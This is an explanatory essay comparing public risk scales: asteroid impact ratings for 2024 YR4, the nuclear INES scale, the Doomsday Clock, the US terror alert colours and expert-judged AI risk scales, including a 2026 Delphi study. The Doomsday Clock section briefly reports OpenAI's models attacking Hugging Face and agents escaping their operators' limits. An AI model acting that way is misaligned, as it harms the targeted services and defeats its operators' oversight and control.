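| Highest Torino level | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Date it reached that level | December 2004 | February 2006 | January 2025 |
| Possible impact date | April 2029 | May 2102 | December 2032 |
| Highest Palermo value | +1.07 | −0.23 | About −0.17 |

The first two Palermo values are from ESA's newsletter. The newsletter gives −0.43 for 2024 YR4 as of 31 January, before the peak, while the standard formula gives −0.17 for a 3.1% chance. On the Palermo scale, 2024 YR4 and 2004 VD17 were almost equally serious at their worst, although 2024 YR4 could have hit in eight years and 2004 VD17 in 96.

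Apophis is 335 metres across, far larger than 2024 YR4, but its impact probability peaked at a similar figure, 2.7% according to Borzych and 3% according to ESA. Astronomers then found Apophis in "precovery" images from early 2004, taken before they knew about the threat. These extended the record of its path by months and quickly ruled out an impact in 2029. A similar search for 2024 YR4 produced only a faint streak from two days before its discovery, so astronomers had to wait for new observations. 2004 VD17 stayed at level 2 for a few months before dropping to 1 and then 0.

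ESA counts about 60 other asteroids that have reached level 1 since 1999, or two to three a year. All of them have since dropped to 0.

### The chance of hitting the Moon

As the range of possible positions for 2024 YR4 moved away from Earth, the Moon took up a larger share of the positions that remained. The estimated chance of a lunar impact rose from 0.8% to 1.7% in late February 2025. It reached 4.3% by June, after the James Webb Space Telescope made one last measurement in May before the asteroid faded from view.

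Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) describes how a team found two brief opportunities in February 2026, when the asteroid would pass in front of a sparse field of stars whose positions were known very precisely. Webb observed it on 18 and 26 February. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the new measurement was accurate to 50 milliarcseconds, whereas the predicted position had been uncertain by 700 milliarcseconds. According to NASA (2026), the asteroid appeared about 500 milliarcseconds from where it would have been if it could still hit the Moon. This gap was ten times the measurement's uncertainty, so astronomers ruled out a lunar impact. They now expect the asteroid to pass the Moon at a distance of 22,900 ± 800 km in 2032.

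*Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) puts the asteroid's diameter at about 61 metres and confirms that it will not hit Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

The Torino scale covers only impacts on Earth, so 2024 YR4 was at level 0 while it had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. Borzych notes that neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office has been instructed to monitor lunar impacts. Debris from such an impact might endanger satellites and astronauts. NASA and ESA published the lunar odds anyway, but readers had no public scale for judging them.

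### What NASA's review found about communication

After interviewing 36 specialists and going through about 900 emails, Borzych concluded that communication with the public had generally gone well. NASA and ESA had released accurate figures, and coordinating their messages had delayed information by no more than a few days. Journalists most often asked why the probability kept changing. ESA advised its spokespeople to point out that a 1% chance of impact means a 99% chance of a miss.

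NASA chose not to publish a map of where the asteroid might land because its officials thought a map would hide the much larger range of positions in which the asteroid missed Earth. An amateur scientist then posted a fairly accurate one, and a newspaper redrew it with a path that crossed several countries that weren't on the original. Some smaller newspapers repeated the error. ESA also released more information earlier than NASA did, so a few outlets wrongly thought NASA wasn't involved. At NASA, senior managers had to approve even a short online summary, although the underlying data were already public. Its orbit specialists suggested approving a basic set of facts in advance, including the current probability and Torino level.

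The more serious failures were in communication between scientists. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance very precisely, but NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have detected 2024 YR4 only until about 29 December. Its operators did not learn of the asteroid's importance in time, and users of an infrared telescope in Hawaii missed their chance to observe it a few days later. No automatic system alerted either group when an asteroid reached level 1. Borzych recommends creating one, and in April 2025 IAWN tested an automatic alert on another asteroid, 2025 FA22, which was at level 1 for a few days.

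Borzych's favourable verdict on public communication warrants some caution. The NASA office that had managed the response commissioned the review, and he relied on interviews, emails and press coverage. He did not survey the public, so his findings cannot show whether people's trust in the ratings changed.

### Do ratings that rise and vanish erode trust?

Every asteroid that has reached level 1 or higher has turned out to be harmless, at least with regard to the possible impact that caused the alarm. People who hear about these cases may conclude that the ratings are exaggerated and ignore the next one.

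Astronomers reply that this pattern is normal and that they say so in advance. Space Daily (2025), reporting ESA's estimate of 1.2% in late January, said that impact probabilities usually rise at first and then quickly drop to zero. If the calculations are accurate, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 3% chance of impact will miss. Apophis and 2024 YR4 both reached about 3%, so there was a 94% chance that both would miss. The two misses are therefore not evidence that the probabilities were too high, nor that they were right, since exaggerated warnings would also have ended in two misses.

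This reply addresses the charge of inaccuracy better than the worry about trust. A reader who has heard several times that the odds of an impact will probably fall to zero may reasonably stop paying attention, and astronomers would have to give the same reassurance in the early weeks of a case that ended in an impact.

Keeping quiet until the orbit was certain would probably be worse. The observations and orbit calculations are public, so outsiders would publish their own versions, as the amateur with the map did. Secrecy would also make it harder to find out whether an asteroid will hit. Astronomers got time on some of the world's largest telescopes because they could show that 2024 YR4 mattered, and data from those telescopes brought its rating down. Without those data, governments might have faced a significant risk for three years, with little chance of improving the estimate from the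 ground. Engineers who studied a possible mission found that a spacecraft would ideally have launched in December 2025, which they considered impossible with current technology.

The public may soon see many more of these temporary ratings. The specialists Borzych consulted gave estimates ranging from several level 1 cases a year to one a month once the Rubin Observatory and NEO Surveyor are both supplying data. The same instruments could shorten each episode. NEO Surveyor would probably have spotted 2024 YR4 a month or two before the telescope in Chile did, and could have followed it for a few weeks longer.

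## The International Nuclear Event Scale

Nuclear regulators rate accidents and lesser safety failures on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and promotes civil nuclear power, developed INES in 1990 with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Several accidents in the 1980s had attracted worldwide press attention, and countries had no common way to describe them. The scale first covered only nuclear installations, but now also covers radiation sources in hospitals and industry, and radioactive cargo. It excludes military activities, deliberate attacks and the doses that patients receive during treatment.

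### Seven levels and three criteria

The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), known as the 2008 edition, gives the rules for rating events. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and an event with no safety significance is level 0. The designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

The table condenses the main criteria. It gives releases in terabecquerels (TBq), and one terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.

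| Level | Radioactivity released | Other ways to reach the level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, major accident | More than about 50,000 TBq | None | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| 6, serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 TBq | A few tens of deaths | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5, accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 TBq | Several deaths, or more than a few per cent of a reactor's fuel melts | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
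| 4, accident with local consequences | Tens to hundreds of TBq | One death, or more than 0.1% of the core's radioactive material escapes from the fuel | Jaslovské Bohunice, Czechoslovakia, 1977 |
| 3, serious incident | Not used | A radiation burn, or a near accident with no safety layers left | Davis-Besse, 2002 |
| 2, incident | Not used | A worker exceeds the annual dose limit, or safety layers fail significantly | |
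| 1, anomaly | Not used | A member of the public exceeds the annual dose limit, or safety layers weaken slightly | |

The table counts only deaths caused directly by a high dose of radiation. Cancers that appear years later count toward the level only through the size of the release.

Raters apply three criteria. "People and the environment" covers radiation doses and releases. "Radiological barriers and controls" covers damage inside a large plant, such as melted fuel, even if nothing escapes. "Defence in depth" covers failures in the layers of protection meant to prevent an accident, even if no accident follows.

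For large releases, raters rate the amount of radioactivity released rather than the doses people received, because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low after a severe accident. They convert each radioactive substance into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. One terabecquerel of caesium-137 counts as 40 terabecquerels of iodine-131, and one of plutonium-239 counts as 10,000. Noble gases, such as xenon, count as zero.

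The manual's worked examples include a reactor fire like the one at Windscale, England, in 1957. The fire released 500 to 700 TBq of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 TBq of caesium-137. Multiplying the caesium figure by 40 and adding the iodine gives a total of 1,300 to 2,300 TBq, which is level 5.

### The highest result sets the level

An event's rating is the highest level it reaches under any of the three criteria. Another of the IAEA's examples closely resembles the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of the reactor core melted but the containment building held.

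| What raters consider | Finding | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactivity released | Far below the threshold for level 4 | Below 4 |
| Doses | At most 0.8 millisieverts off site, with workers well within their limits | 0 |
| Barriers and controls | More than 10% of the fuel melted | 5 |
| Defence in depth | Cannot give more than 3 | 3 at most |
| **Final rating** | | **5** |

Averaging these results would have let the low doses offset the severity of the core melt. Without the barrier criterion, the accident would have rated only level 3, the same as a near accident in which no fuel melted.

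The scale can put very different events at the same level. In an example that matches the 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, two people took a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open, and four people died. The release was far too small for level 4, but the IAEA suggests treating more than three deaths as "several", so the accident was rated level 5. The Three Mile Island accident is also rated level 5, although nobody received a dangerous dose.

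### How defence in depth rates a near accident

Most events at nuclear plants are equipment or procedural failures that harm nobody. A scale based only on harm would rate them all 0, even those that nearly caused a disaster. The International Nuclear Event Scale distinguishes between them using a criterion called defence in depth. Cynthia Jones of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown?* that this criterion covers how well the safety provisions worked and how close the event came to causing a problem.

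Suppose a reactor has four diesel generators to power its cooling if it loses outside electricity. If one fails a routine test while the other three work, the event is rated level 0. If staff discover that all four have been out of order for a month, the event would probably be rated level 3, provided the plant had no other protection. Outside power never failed during that month, but power cuts are common enough that it easily could have.

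For a reactor in operation, the basic rating depends on the condition of the safety systems and whether anything happened that required them to work:

| Condition of the safety systems | Nothing required them to work | Something required them to work |
|---|---|---|
| Fully working | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| At the minimum the plant's operating rules allow | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| Below that minimum but still adequate | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
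| Inadequate | 1 to 3 | At least 3, depending on the consequences |

The level within each range depends partly on how often engineers expect the triggering event. If the safety systems were inadequate but the trigger didn't occur, a common trigger gives a higher level, because an accident was more likely. If the trigger occurred and the systems worked fully, a rare trigger gives a higher level, because the plant failed to prevent something that should almost never happen.

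Raters can add one level if the event exposed poor procedures, a weak safety culture or a single cause that could disable several systems at once. Even then, an event cannot rate above level 3 on defence in depth alone. This cap keeps near accidents below actual accidents, but it also means even the most serious near accident rates no higher than a single radiation burn.

The best-known American example is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel in March 2002. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) describes how cooling water had leaked through cracks and left boric acid, which ate through the steel. Only 9.5 mm of stainless steel lining remained, and engineers had never intended it to bear the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost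 cooling water and needed its emergency systems. The GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, called the corrosion the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

Published lists of INES ratings put Davis-Besse at level 3, although nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped. The 2008 manual was not yet in use, but its method shows how such a rating could arise. Raters first assume that the damaged part had failed, then lower the level if failure was unlikely. With all emergency systems working, a small loss of cooling water would give level 1 and a larger, rarer one level 2. Weak safety culture, which the NRC found was one of the root causes, could add another level. Davis-Besse would therefore be rated level 2 or 3. Level 3 requires assuming the larger leak and making no reduction for the chance that the lining would have held.

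### National ratings and Fukushima

The country where an event happens normally rates it, through an official called an INES national officer. According to the European Nuclear Society, almost 80 countries have appointed one. The IAEA runs the website where these officers post ratings. It asks them to report events at level 2 or above, and any event that attracts international interest, within 24 hours if possible. Participation is voluntary. The NRC does not require American plants to use INES, but it has committed to sending the IAEA ratings for events that meet these criteria.

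If the facts are still unclear, the country should issue a provisional rating and later explain any difference from the final one. Raters base the provisional rating on what has happened so far, even if a much larger release could follow, so the early rating of a worsening accident is likely to be too low.

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, raised the rating for Fukushima Daiichi three times after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011:

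| Date | Provisional level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 3 | Emergency cooling had failed |
| 12 March | 4 | Radioactive material had escaped from Unit 1 |
| 18 March | 5 | Fuel had melted in Units 1, 2 and 3, each rated separately |
| 12 April | 7 | The regulator estimated the total release from the site |

Japan's first rating was the highest that defence in depth allowed. The delay before its final rating is harder to justify. On 15 March, while Japan's rating was still 4, France's nuclear regulator said publicly that the accident was at level 6. Most of the radioactivity had already escaped by 12 April, so the jump from 5 to 7 reflected better estimates, but a newspaper reader could easily have thought that the accident had suddenly got worse.

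The regulator estimated the release at 370,000 TBq, and Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission put it at 630,000 TBq. Both figures are far above the 50,000 TBq needed for level 7, so the rating didn't depend on which estimate was right.

An INES level triggers no emergency action, whereas a 1% impact probability obliged NASA to alert other agencies about the asteroid 2024 YR4. The IAEA tells governments not to base their response on an INES level, and raters must ignore whether officials ordered an evacuation.

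### The cap at 7 and Smythe's magnitude scale

Fukushima and Chernobyl are both rated level 7, but Chernobyl released far more radioactive material. The IAEA's example based on Chernobyl gives a release equivalent to 5.4 million TBq of iodine-131, more than 100 times the threshold for level 7. The two Japanese estimates of Fukushima's release are about 7% and 12% of that amount. If the scale continued in tenfold steps beyond level 7, level 8 would start at 500,000 TBq and level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would then be rated 9, and Fukushima 7 or 8 depending on the estimate.

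The geophysicist David Smythe proposed an open-ended replacement in 2011. Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, argued that Fukushima had shown INES to be "not fit for purpose". His Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale (NAMS) uses a formula:

M = log₁₀(20 × R)

R is the radioactivity released, in terabecquerels. Each whole step means ten times the release, as on INES, but the scale has no maximum and allows decimal values. Smythe chose the factor of 20 to keep the results for reference events close to their INES levels.

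The formula removes the cap but still depends on uncertain estimates. For the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym, a Soviet nuclear site, Smythe's *Appendix* (2011) reports estimates from 74,000 to 1.85 million TBq, which give magnitudes from 6.2 to 7.6, and uses 7.3. Even the lowest release estimate would put Kyshtym at INES level 7 if it were an iodine equivalent. The IAEA's example based on the same accident gives about 20,500 TBq and level 6. The two figures probably measure slightly different things, since the IAEA weights each substance by the dose it gives people.

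That weighting matters most for Three Mile Island, whose NAMS magnitude of 7.9 is higher than Fukushima's 7.5 and almost equal to Chernobyl's 8.0. This is probably because Three Mile Island released mostly noble gases, which INES counts as zero. NAMS can therefore be more precise than INES about the amount of radioactivity released but much less informative about the danger to people.

### Levels compared with accident costs

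Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compared INES with the cost of nuclear accidents. They collected 174 events from 1946 to 2014, of which 72 had an INES score. The costs included destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost production and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. These are some of their costliest events, in 2013 dollars:

| Event | INES | NAMS | Cost, billions |
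|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, 2011 | 7 | 7.5 | $166.1 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 7 | 8.0 | $32.1 |
| Rocky Flats, United States, 1957 | 5 | 5.2 | $8.2 |
| Sellafield, England, July 1955 | 3 | −2.4 | $2.9 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 5 | 7.9 | $2.8 |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | 6 | 7.3 | $2.4 |

On average, the cost of an event rose by a factor of about 2.7 with each INES level, not ten. The costs of level 3 and level 4 events did not differ significantly. Wheatley and colleagues extended the fitted line and calculated that Fukushima would need to be at level 10.6, and Chernobyl at about level 9, to match their costs.

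These mismatches don't prove that the INES levels are wrong, because the IAEA never defined the levels by cost, and cost is a poor guide to radiation danger. The third most expensive event in the data, at $15.5 billion, happened in Tsuruga, Japan, in December 1995, when the Monju reactor leaked sodium coolant but released no radiation. Costs also depend on nearby land prices, how long a plant stays shut and how thoroughly a government cleans up. Fukushima cost five times as much as Chernobyl, although it released much less radioactive material.

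NAMS magnitude is closer to what INES is supposed to measure. Wheatley and colleagues found that it rose by 1.7 for each INES level instead of 1, and concluded that large releases were rated too low on INES. The cap at level 7 and the very high magnitude for Three Mile Island both account for part of the steeper rise.

### How often severe accidents happen

Wheatley and colleagues also used their data to estimate how often costly accidents happen, dividing the number of events each year by the number of reactors operating to allow for the industry's growth. The rate of events costing at least $20 million fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl and then levelled off. They estimated the 2015 rate at 0.002 to 0.003 events per reactor, or about one a year for the 388 reactors then running.

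The median cost of these events also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the most expensive accidents became more extreme. In the later data, an accident ten times as costly was only about 3.5 times as rare. A few events therefore account for most of the combined cost of all 174, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60%.

The largest accidents may be worse than this pattern predicts. Wheatley and colleagues call such outliers "dragon-kings" and suggest that, past a certain point, failures set off further failures and the accident runs out of control. In the NAMS data, four accidents with magnitudes between 7 and 8 form a cluster well above the rest (p = 0.04). However, only 15 accidents were large enough for the analysis, and one of the four is Three Mile Island. If its magnitude comes mainly from noble gases, the evidence for a separate class of runaway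 accidents is weaker than the p-value suggests.

In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, Chernobyl within 27 and Fukushima within 50. These forecasts use the highest of their accident rates and assume that dragon-kings exist, with the top of the curve fitted to five events. Under their lowest rate and without dragon-kings, the yearly chance of losses as large as Fukushima's falls from 1.3% to 0.54%, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 130 years. They acknowledge "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

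The count may also be uneven across regions. The researchers counted about three times as many costly events per reactor in North America as in Western Europe from 1980 to 2014. American plants may have been less reliable, but the researchers searched English-language sources, which probably made American events easier to find.

### The incentive to choose a low level

A government that rates a nuclear accident in its own country may have reasons to choose a low level, since it may own the plant, have licensed it or want to build more. Wheatley and colleagues add that the IAEA has a conflict of interest because it both promotes and oversees nuclear power. Smythe calls the agency "essentially a trade association".

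There is limited evidence that events are underrated. Wheatley and colleagues found that INES scores fell more than costs did after 1980, which they regard as a possible sign that ratings had become too lenient. But INES did not exist until 1990, so scores for earlier events were assigned in retrospect, perhaps by different standards. Japan also moved Fukushima to the top level, though only after a month, which shows that a country can give its own accident the worst possible rating.

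Missing ratings make it hard for outsiders to check whether countries rate similar events alike. Wheatley and colleagues found scores for 74% of the events they studied in Western Europe but only 20% of those in North America, and they complained that the IAEA did not publish a historical database of ratings.

### The IAEA's position and the unfinished revision

The IAEA describes INES as a communication tool that helps the public put an event in perspective, and advises against using it to compare the safety of plants, companies or countries. Countries report minor events differently, and serious ones are too rare for meaningful comparisons.

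The IAEA had set out this position before Fukushima. It answers the complaint that INES doesn't track costs, but is less convincing as a defence of the cap. If INES is meant to put events in perspective, giving the same rating to two accidents whose releases differ by a factor of about ten is a failure of communication, even if both ratings follow the rules.

In April 2018, more than 70 participants from 51 countries and two international organisations reviewed a draft of a new INES manual. According to the IAEA (2018), the draft drew on experience from Fukushima, updated the technical data behind the criteria and added a chapter on communicating with the public. None of the changes the IAEA described would add a level above 7 or transfer responsibility for rating events from national governments to an independent body.

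The 2008 edition still appears to be the one in use in 2026. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a page from Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA, still refers to it. The NRC reissued its directive on taking part in INES in January 2026, and its *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026) describes the revision as an update of organisational information, titles and references.

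## Scales set by expert judgement

Neither full-scale nuclear war nor a catastrophe caused by AI has ever happened, so neither has a usable base rate. Public ratings of such dangers therefore have to rely on expert judgement. Readers can test such a rating by asking what observation would lead the experts to change it and what later event could show that they were wrong.

### The Doomsday Clock

The first Doomsday Clock, in 1947, stood at seven minutes to midnight, where midnight represents global catastrophe. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the artist Martyl Langsdorf put the hands there because "it suited my eye". The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, later moved them at his own discretion after talking to other experts. After he died in 1973, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board took over. Its members specialise in nuclear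 weapons, climate and technology. They review the setting once a year and consult a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to a press release from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

The hands of the Doomsday Clock have moved 27 times, 19 of them towards midnight, including all three moves since 2022. They usually move back after arms control treaties, as in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and forward after new weapons and wars. The board has formally considered climate change since 2007 and more recently added disinformation and new technologies.

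On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The board blamed increasingly aggressive and nationalistic behaviour by Russia, China, the United States and other major powers, which it said was undermining cooperation on nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) mostly discusses AI in terms of how people might use it. Some researchers fear that someone will use AI to design new pathogens. Armed forces are adding it to their command systems, and the head of US Strategic Command has said that it could one day support decisions about nuclear weapons, although a human would always make the final choice. The board replied that relying too heavily on systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect would be dangerous even then. It also warned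 that AI-generated falsehoods make it harder for societies to deal with every other threat, and criticised the US government for revoking an executive order on AI safety. The statement came out six months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and its section on AI doesn't discuss agents that escape their operators' limits. The board also didn't specify how many of the four seconds were due to AI.

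The main objection to the Clock is that no formula or measurement fixes its position. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, accepted this in an interview for The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*. She said the board judges whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. She also said the Clock is a symbol meant to remind people they can control these dangers.

Her answer reasonably explains the direction of each move, but not its size. In 2025 the board moved the Doomsday Clock's hands by one second and told readers to treat even that as a sign of extreme danger, whereas earlier boards had moved them by whole minutes. The clock has no anchor that defines how much danger a second represents. Comparisons across decades are even less reliable, because the first setting was a graphic design choice and the list of dangers has grown since.

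It is also hard to predict which events will move the Clock. The hands did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the board did not change the setting because, Bronson said, it had already allowed for the rising tension. The following January it moved the Clock forward ten seconds, largely because of the war.

The Doomsday Clock is best read as a yearly editorial by well-informed people, because no event short of the catastrophe that midnight represents could show that a setting was wrong. In 1953 the Bulletin warned that after "only a few more swings of the pendulum" atomic explosions would strike from Moscow to Chicago. No such explosions followed, but the warning gave no date, and the editors could fairly say that the danger had been real.

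### The US colour-coded terror alert

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism. The levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The scale started at yellow, and these were all the increases before the government withdrew it in 2011:

| Dates | Level | Where it applied | Main reason given |
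|---|---|---|---|
| 10–24 September 2002 | Orange | Whole country | Possible attacks on the anniversary of 11 September |
| 7–27 February 2003 | Orange | Whole country | Reports of plans to attack hotels and apartment buildings |
| 17 March – 16 April 2003 | Orange | Whole country | Possible retaliation for the invasion of Iraq |
| 20–30 May 2003 | Orange | Whole country | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
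| 21 December 2003 – 9 January 2004 | Orange | Whole country | More intelligence reports of threats around the holidays |
| 1 August – 10 November 2004 | Orange | Financial firms in and around New York and Washington | Specific information about targets |
| 7 July – 12 August 2005 | Orange | Public transport | Bombings in London |
| From 10 August 2006 | Red for flights from Britain until 13 August, orange for other flights | Aviation | A plot to blow up airliners |

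Over nine years, the country as a whole spent about 93 days at orange and the rest at yellow. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* noted that the government never lowered the level to blue or green, so yellow was effectively the bottom of the scale. Red applied only to some flights, for three days. After August 2006 the ratings stopped changing, and the rating for air passengers stayed at orange for more than four years.

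In 2009 a task force of 17 people, including mayors, governors and police chiefs, reviewed the colour-coded scale. Its co-chair, Fran Townsend, presented the findings at a meeting recorded in the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). The task force thought the colours had worked reasonably well for police and emergency services, who knew what the government expected of them at each level, but badly for the public. The Transparency Policy Project had similarly concluded that most warnings were too vague for citizens, businesses or officials to act on.

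Townsend said the alert level tended to rise without any system for lowering it. At the same meeting, a council member said New York and Washington were in "a permanent orange", and the chairman replied that he thought most of the country was still at yellow. The task force also called for written criteria for changing the level and for staff to manage alerts. According to the extract from its report in Security Debrief, the alert system had no dedicated staff for a crisis.

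The task force split evenly on whether to keep a graded scale, but all its members agreed that one would need major changes, including three levels instead of five and "guarded" as the normal state. They wanted alerts to name the region or industry at risk and tell people what to do. Officials who wanted to keep a raised level would have to justify it, and the government would explain afterwards what had happened.

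In 2011 the US government replaced its colour-coded terrorism threat levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which was meant to issue alerts about specific, credible threats. Grossman (2015), in a Stanford thesis on both systems, found that the new one had issued no alerts in its first four years. It may be that no threat met the standard, or that officials had become too reluctant to issue an alert.

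People outside government could not judge whether the alert colours were right. The evidence was mostly secret, and an orange alert that ended without an attack could have been a false alarm or a successful deterrent. Asteroid warnings nearly always end in a miss too, but each comes with a probability that astronomers can check against the results over many cases. Because orange had no probability attached, even a long record of alerts could not have shown whether officials had used it too often.

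### Six colours for global catastrophes

In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) proposed a scale for comparing threats as different as asteroids and AI. They modelled it on the Torino scale and chose six colours: white, green, yellow, orange, red and purple. When researchers can estimate a danger's probability, they use it to set the colour, with adjustments for severity and other factors. The probability always covers the next 100 years, because figures for different periods would be hard to compare. For example, a 1% chance every year adds up to about 63% over a century.

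When a danger has no usable probability, a group of experts would choose its colour according to how much preventive action it requires. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Turchin and Denkenberger argued that the right precautions often depend little on the exact probability. For example, a city needs a fire brigade whether its chance of a major fire in the next decade is 20% or 60%.

They rated AI red, the highest colour they gave any danger in their summary. Nuclear war, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and a large global loss of food production were orange. Natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming were yellow, and asteroids were green. They used the second method for AI because they considered its probability unknown.

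This method makes the scale circular for the dangers that most need one. A government might consult the scale to decide how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, but the experts must decide how much prevention is necessary before they can choose red, so the colour would be a recommendation rather than a measurement. Turchin and Denkenberger could reply that each colour has both a range of probabilities and a matching level of prevention, so the two methods give comparable results. But if red for AI is equivalent to red for a danger with a known probability, it implies the kind of probability claim they wanted to avoid.

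Ratings also depend on how broadly the experts define each danger. A reader of their post objected to the yellow rating for global warming, since some harmful warming seems very likely this century. Turchin answered that the scale should cover sudden, one-off catastrophes, because otherwise cancer might qualify. AI raises the same problem because it could cause a single disaster or do gradual damage for decades, and one colour doesn't distinguish between them.

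New evidence could change some of these colours in a predictable way. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, the probability of impact would put it in a higher band. The AI rating would change only if the experts changed their minds about the precautions AI requires, and they haven't specified what would persuade them. A century without an AI catastrophe wouldn't prove the red rating wrong, since the precautions might have prevented one.

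### Dorigo's Torino scale for AI

The physicist Tommaso Dorigo stayed closer to the Torino scale in a sketch he published on Science 2.0, after signing an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. He placed threats on a grid of likelihood and severity and gave each an index from 0 to 10. Likelihood has five bands, from "very low" (1 in 10,000 or less) to "very high" (50% or more). Severity has three levels:

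| Severity | What it covers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Effects limited to one area, topic or closed system | 0 to 4 |
| Medium | Major disruption to society or the environment | 4 to 8, depending on likelihood |
| High | A threat to humanity's existence | 9 if the likelihood is very low, otherwise 10 |

Dorigo applied the scale to seven threats and estimated the likelihood of each over 10 years, 30 years and a longer period. He considered a lasting loss of trust in news almost certain in the near term, but expected countermeasures to reduce it later. His estimate for AI weapons rose from low to medium and then high. He thought handing critical systems to algorithms was riskiest in the short term, before engineers learned to test them properly. His example was the Soviet early-warning system that mistook sunlight for American missiles in 1983, when human doubt about the alarm may have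 prevented a nuclear war.

The last threat on Dorigo's list is a superintelligent system with goals that conflict with humanity's. Because this would threaten human existence, it scores at least 9 however unlikely it is. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would rank above a near-certain collapse of the stock market. Even reassuring research could not lower the score for superintelligence below 9, whereas further observation can bring even a very large asteroid down to 0 on the Torino scale. The rule also conflicts with Dorigo's stated aim of directing attention to the threats with the highest product of likelihood and severity.

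Dorigo called his likelihoods "totally arbitrary" and said that nobody should use the index to allocate resources. He hoped that disagreement over the numbers would start a more disciplined discussion. His 10-year and 30-year estimates could turn out badly wrong, but because he considered them guesses, that would reveal little about the scale.

### The 2026 Delphi study

Researchers often ask a large panel of experts because a single scientist's guesses are easy to dismiss. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see what the others said and can then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a Delphi study with three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025.

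The 272 experts came from 37 countries, although 79% were in Europe or North America. Each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. Of the original group, 214 completed all three rounds.

The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad the harm was likely to be over the next five years. Experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective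 measures.

Suppose an expert gives 5 points to negligible harm, 15 to minor, 30 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic. The chance of catastrophe is 20%. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and weighting each by its points gives a mean severity of 3.45. The researchers averaged both figures across experts. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity without new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe with practical safeguards |
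|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Mean severity differs little among these five risks and, like any average of ordinal levels, has no clear meaning. The chance of catastrophe is more informative, but the intervals overlap so much that another panel could easily rank the top few risks differently.

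Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new safeguards were added. With practical safeguards, they estimated a lower mean severity for every risk, but still gave all of them at least a 5% chance of catastrophe and five of them more than 10%. The description of these safeguards was brief, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

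#### What the panel meant by a catastrophe

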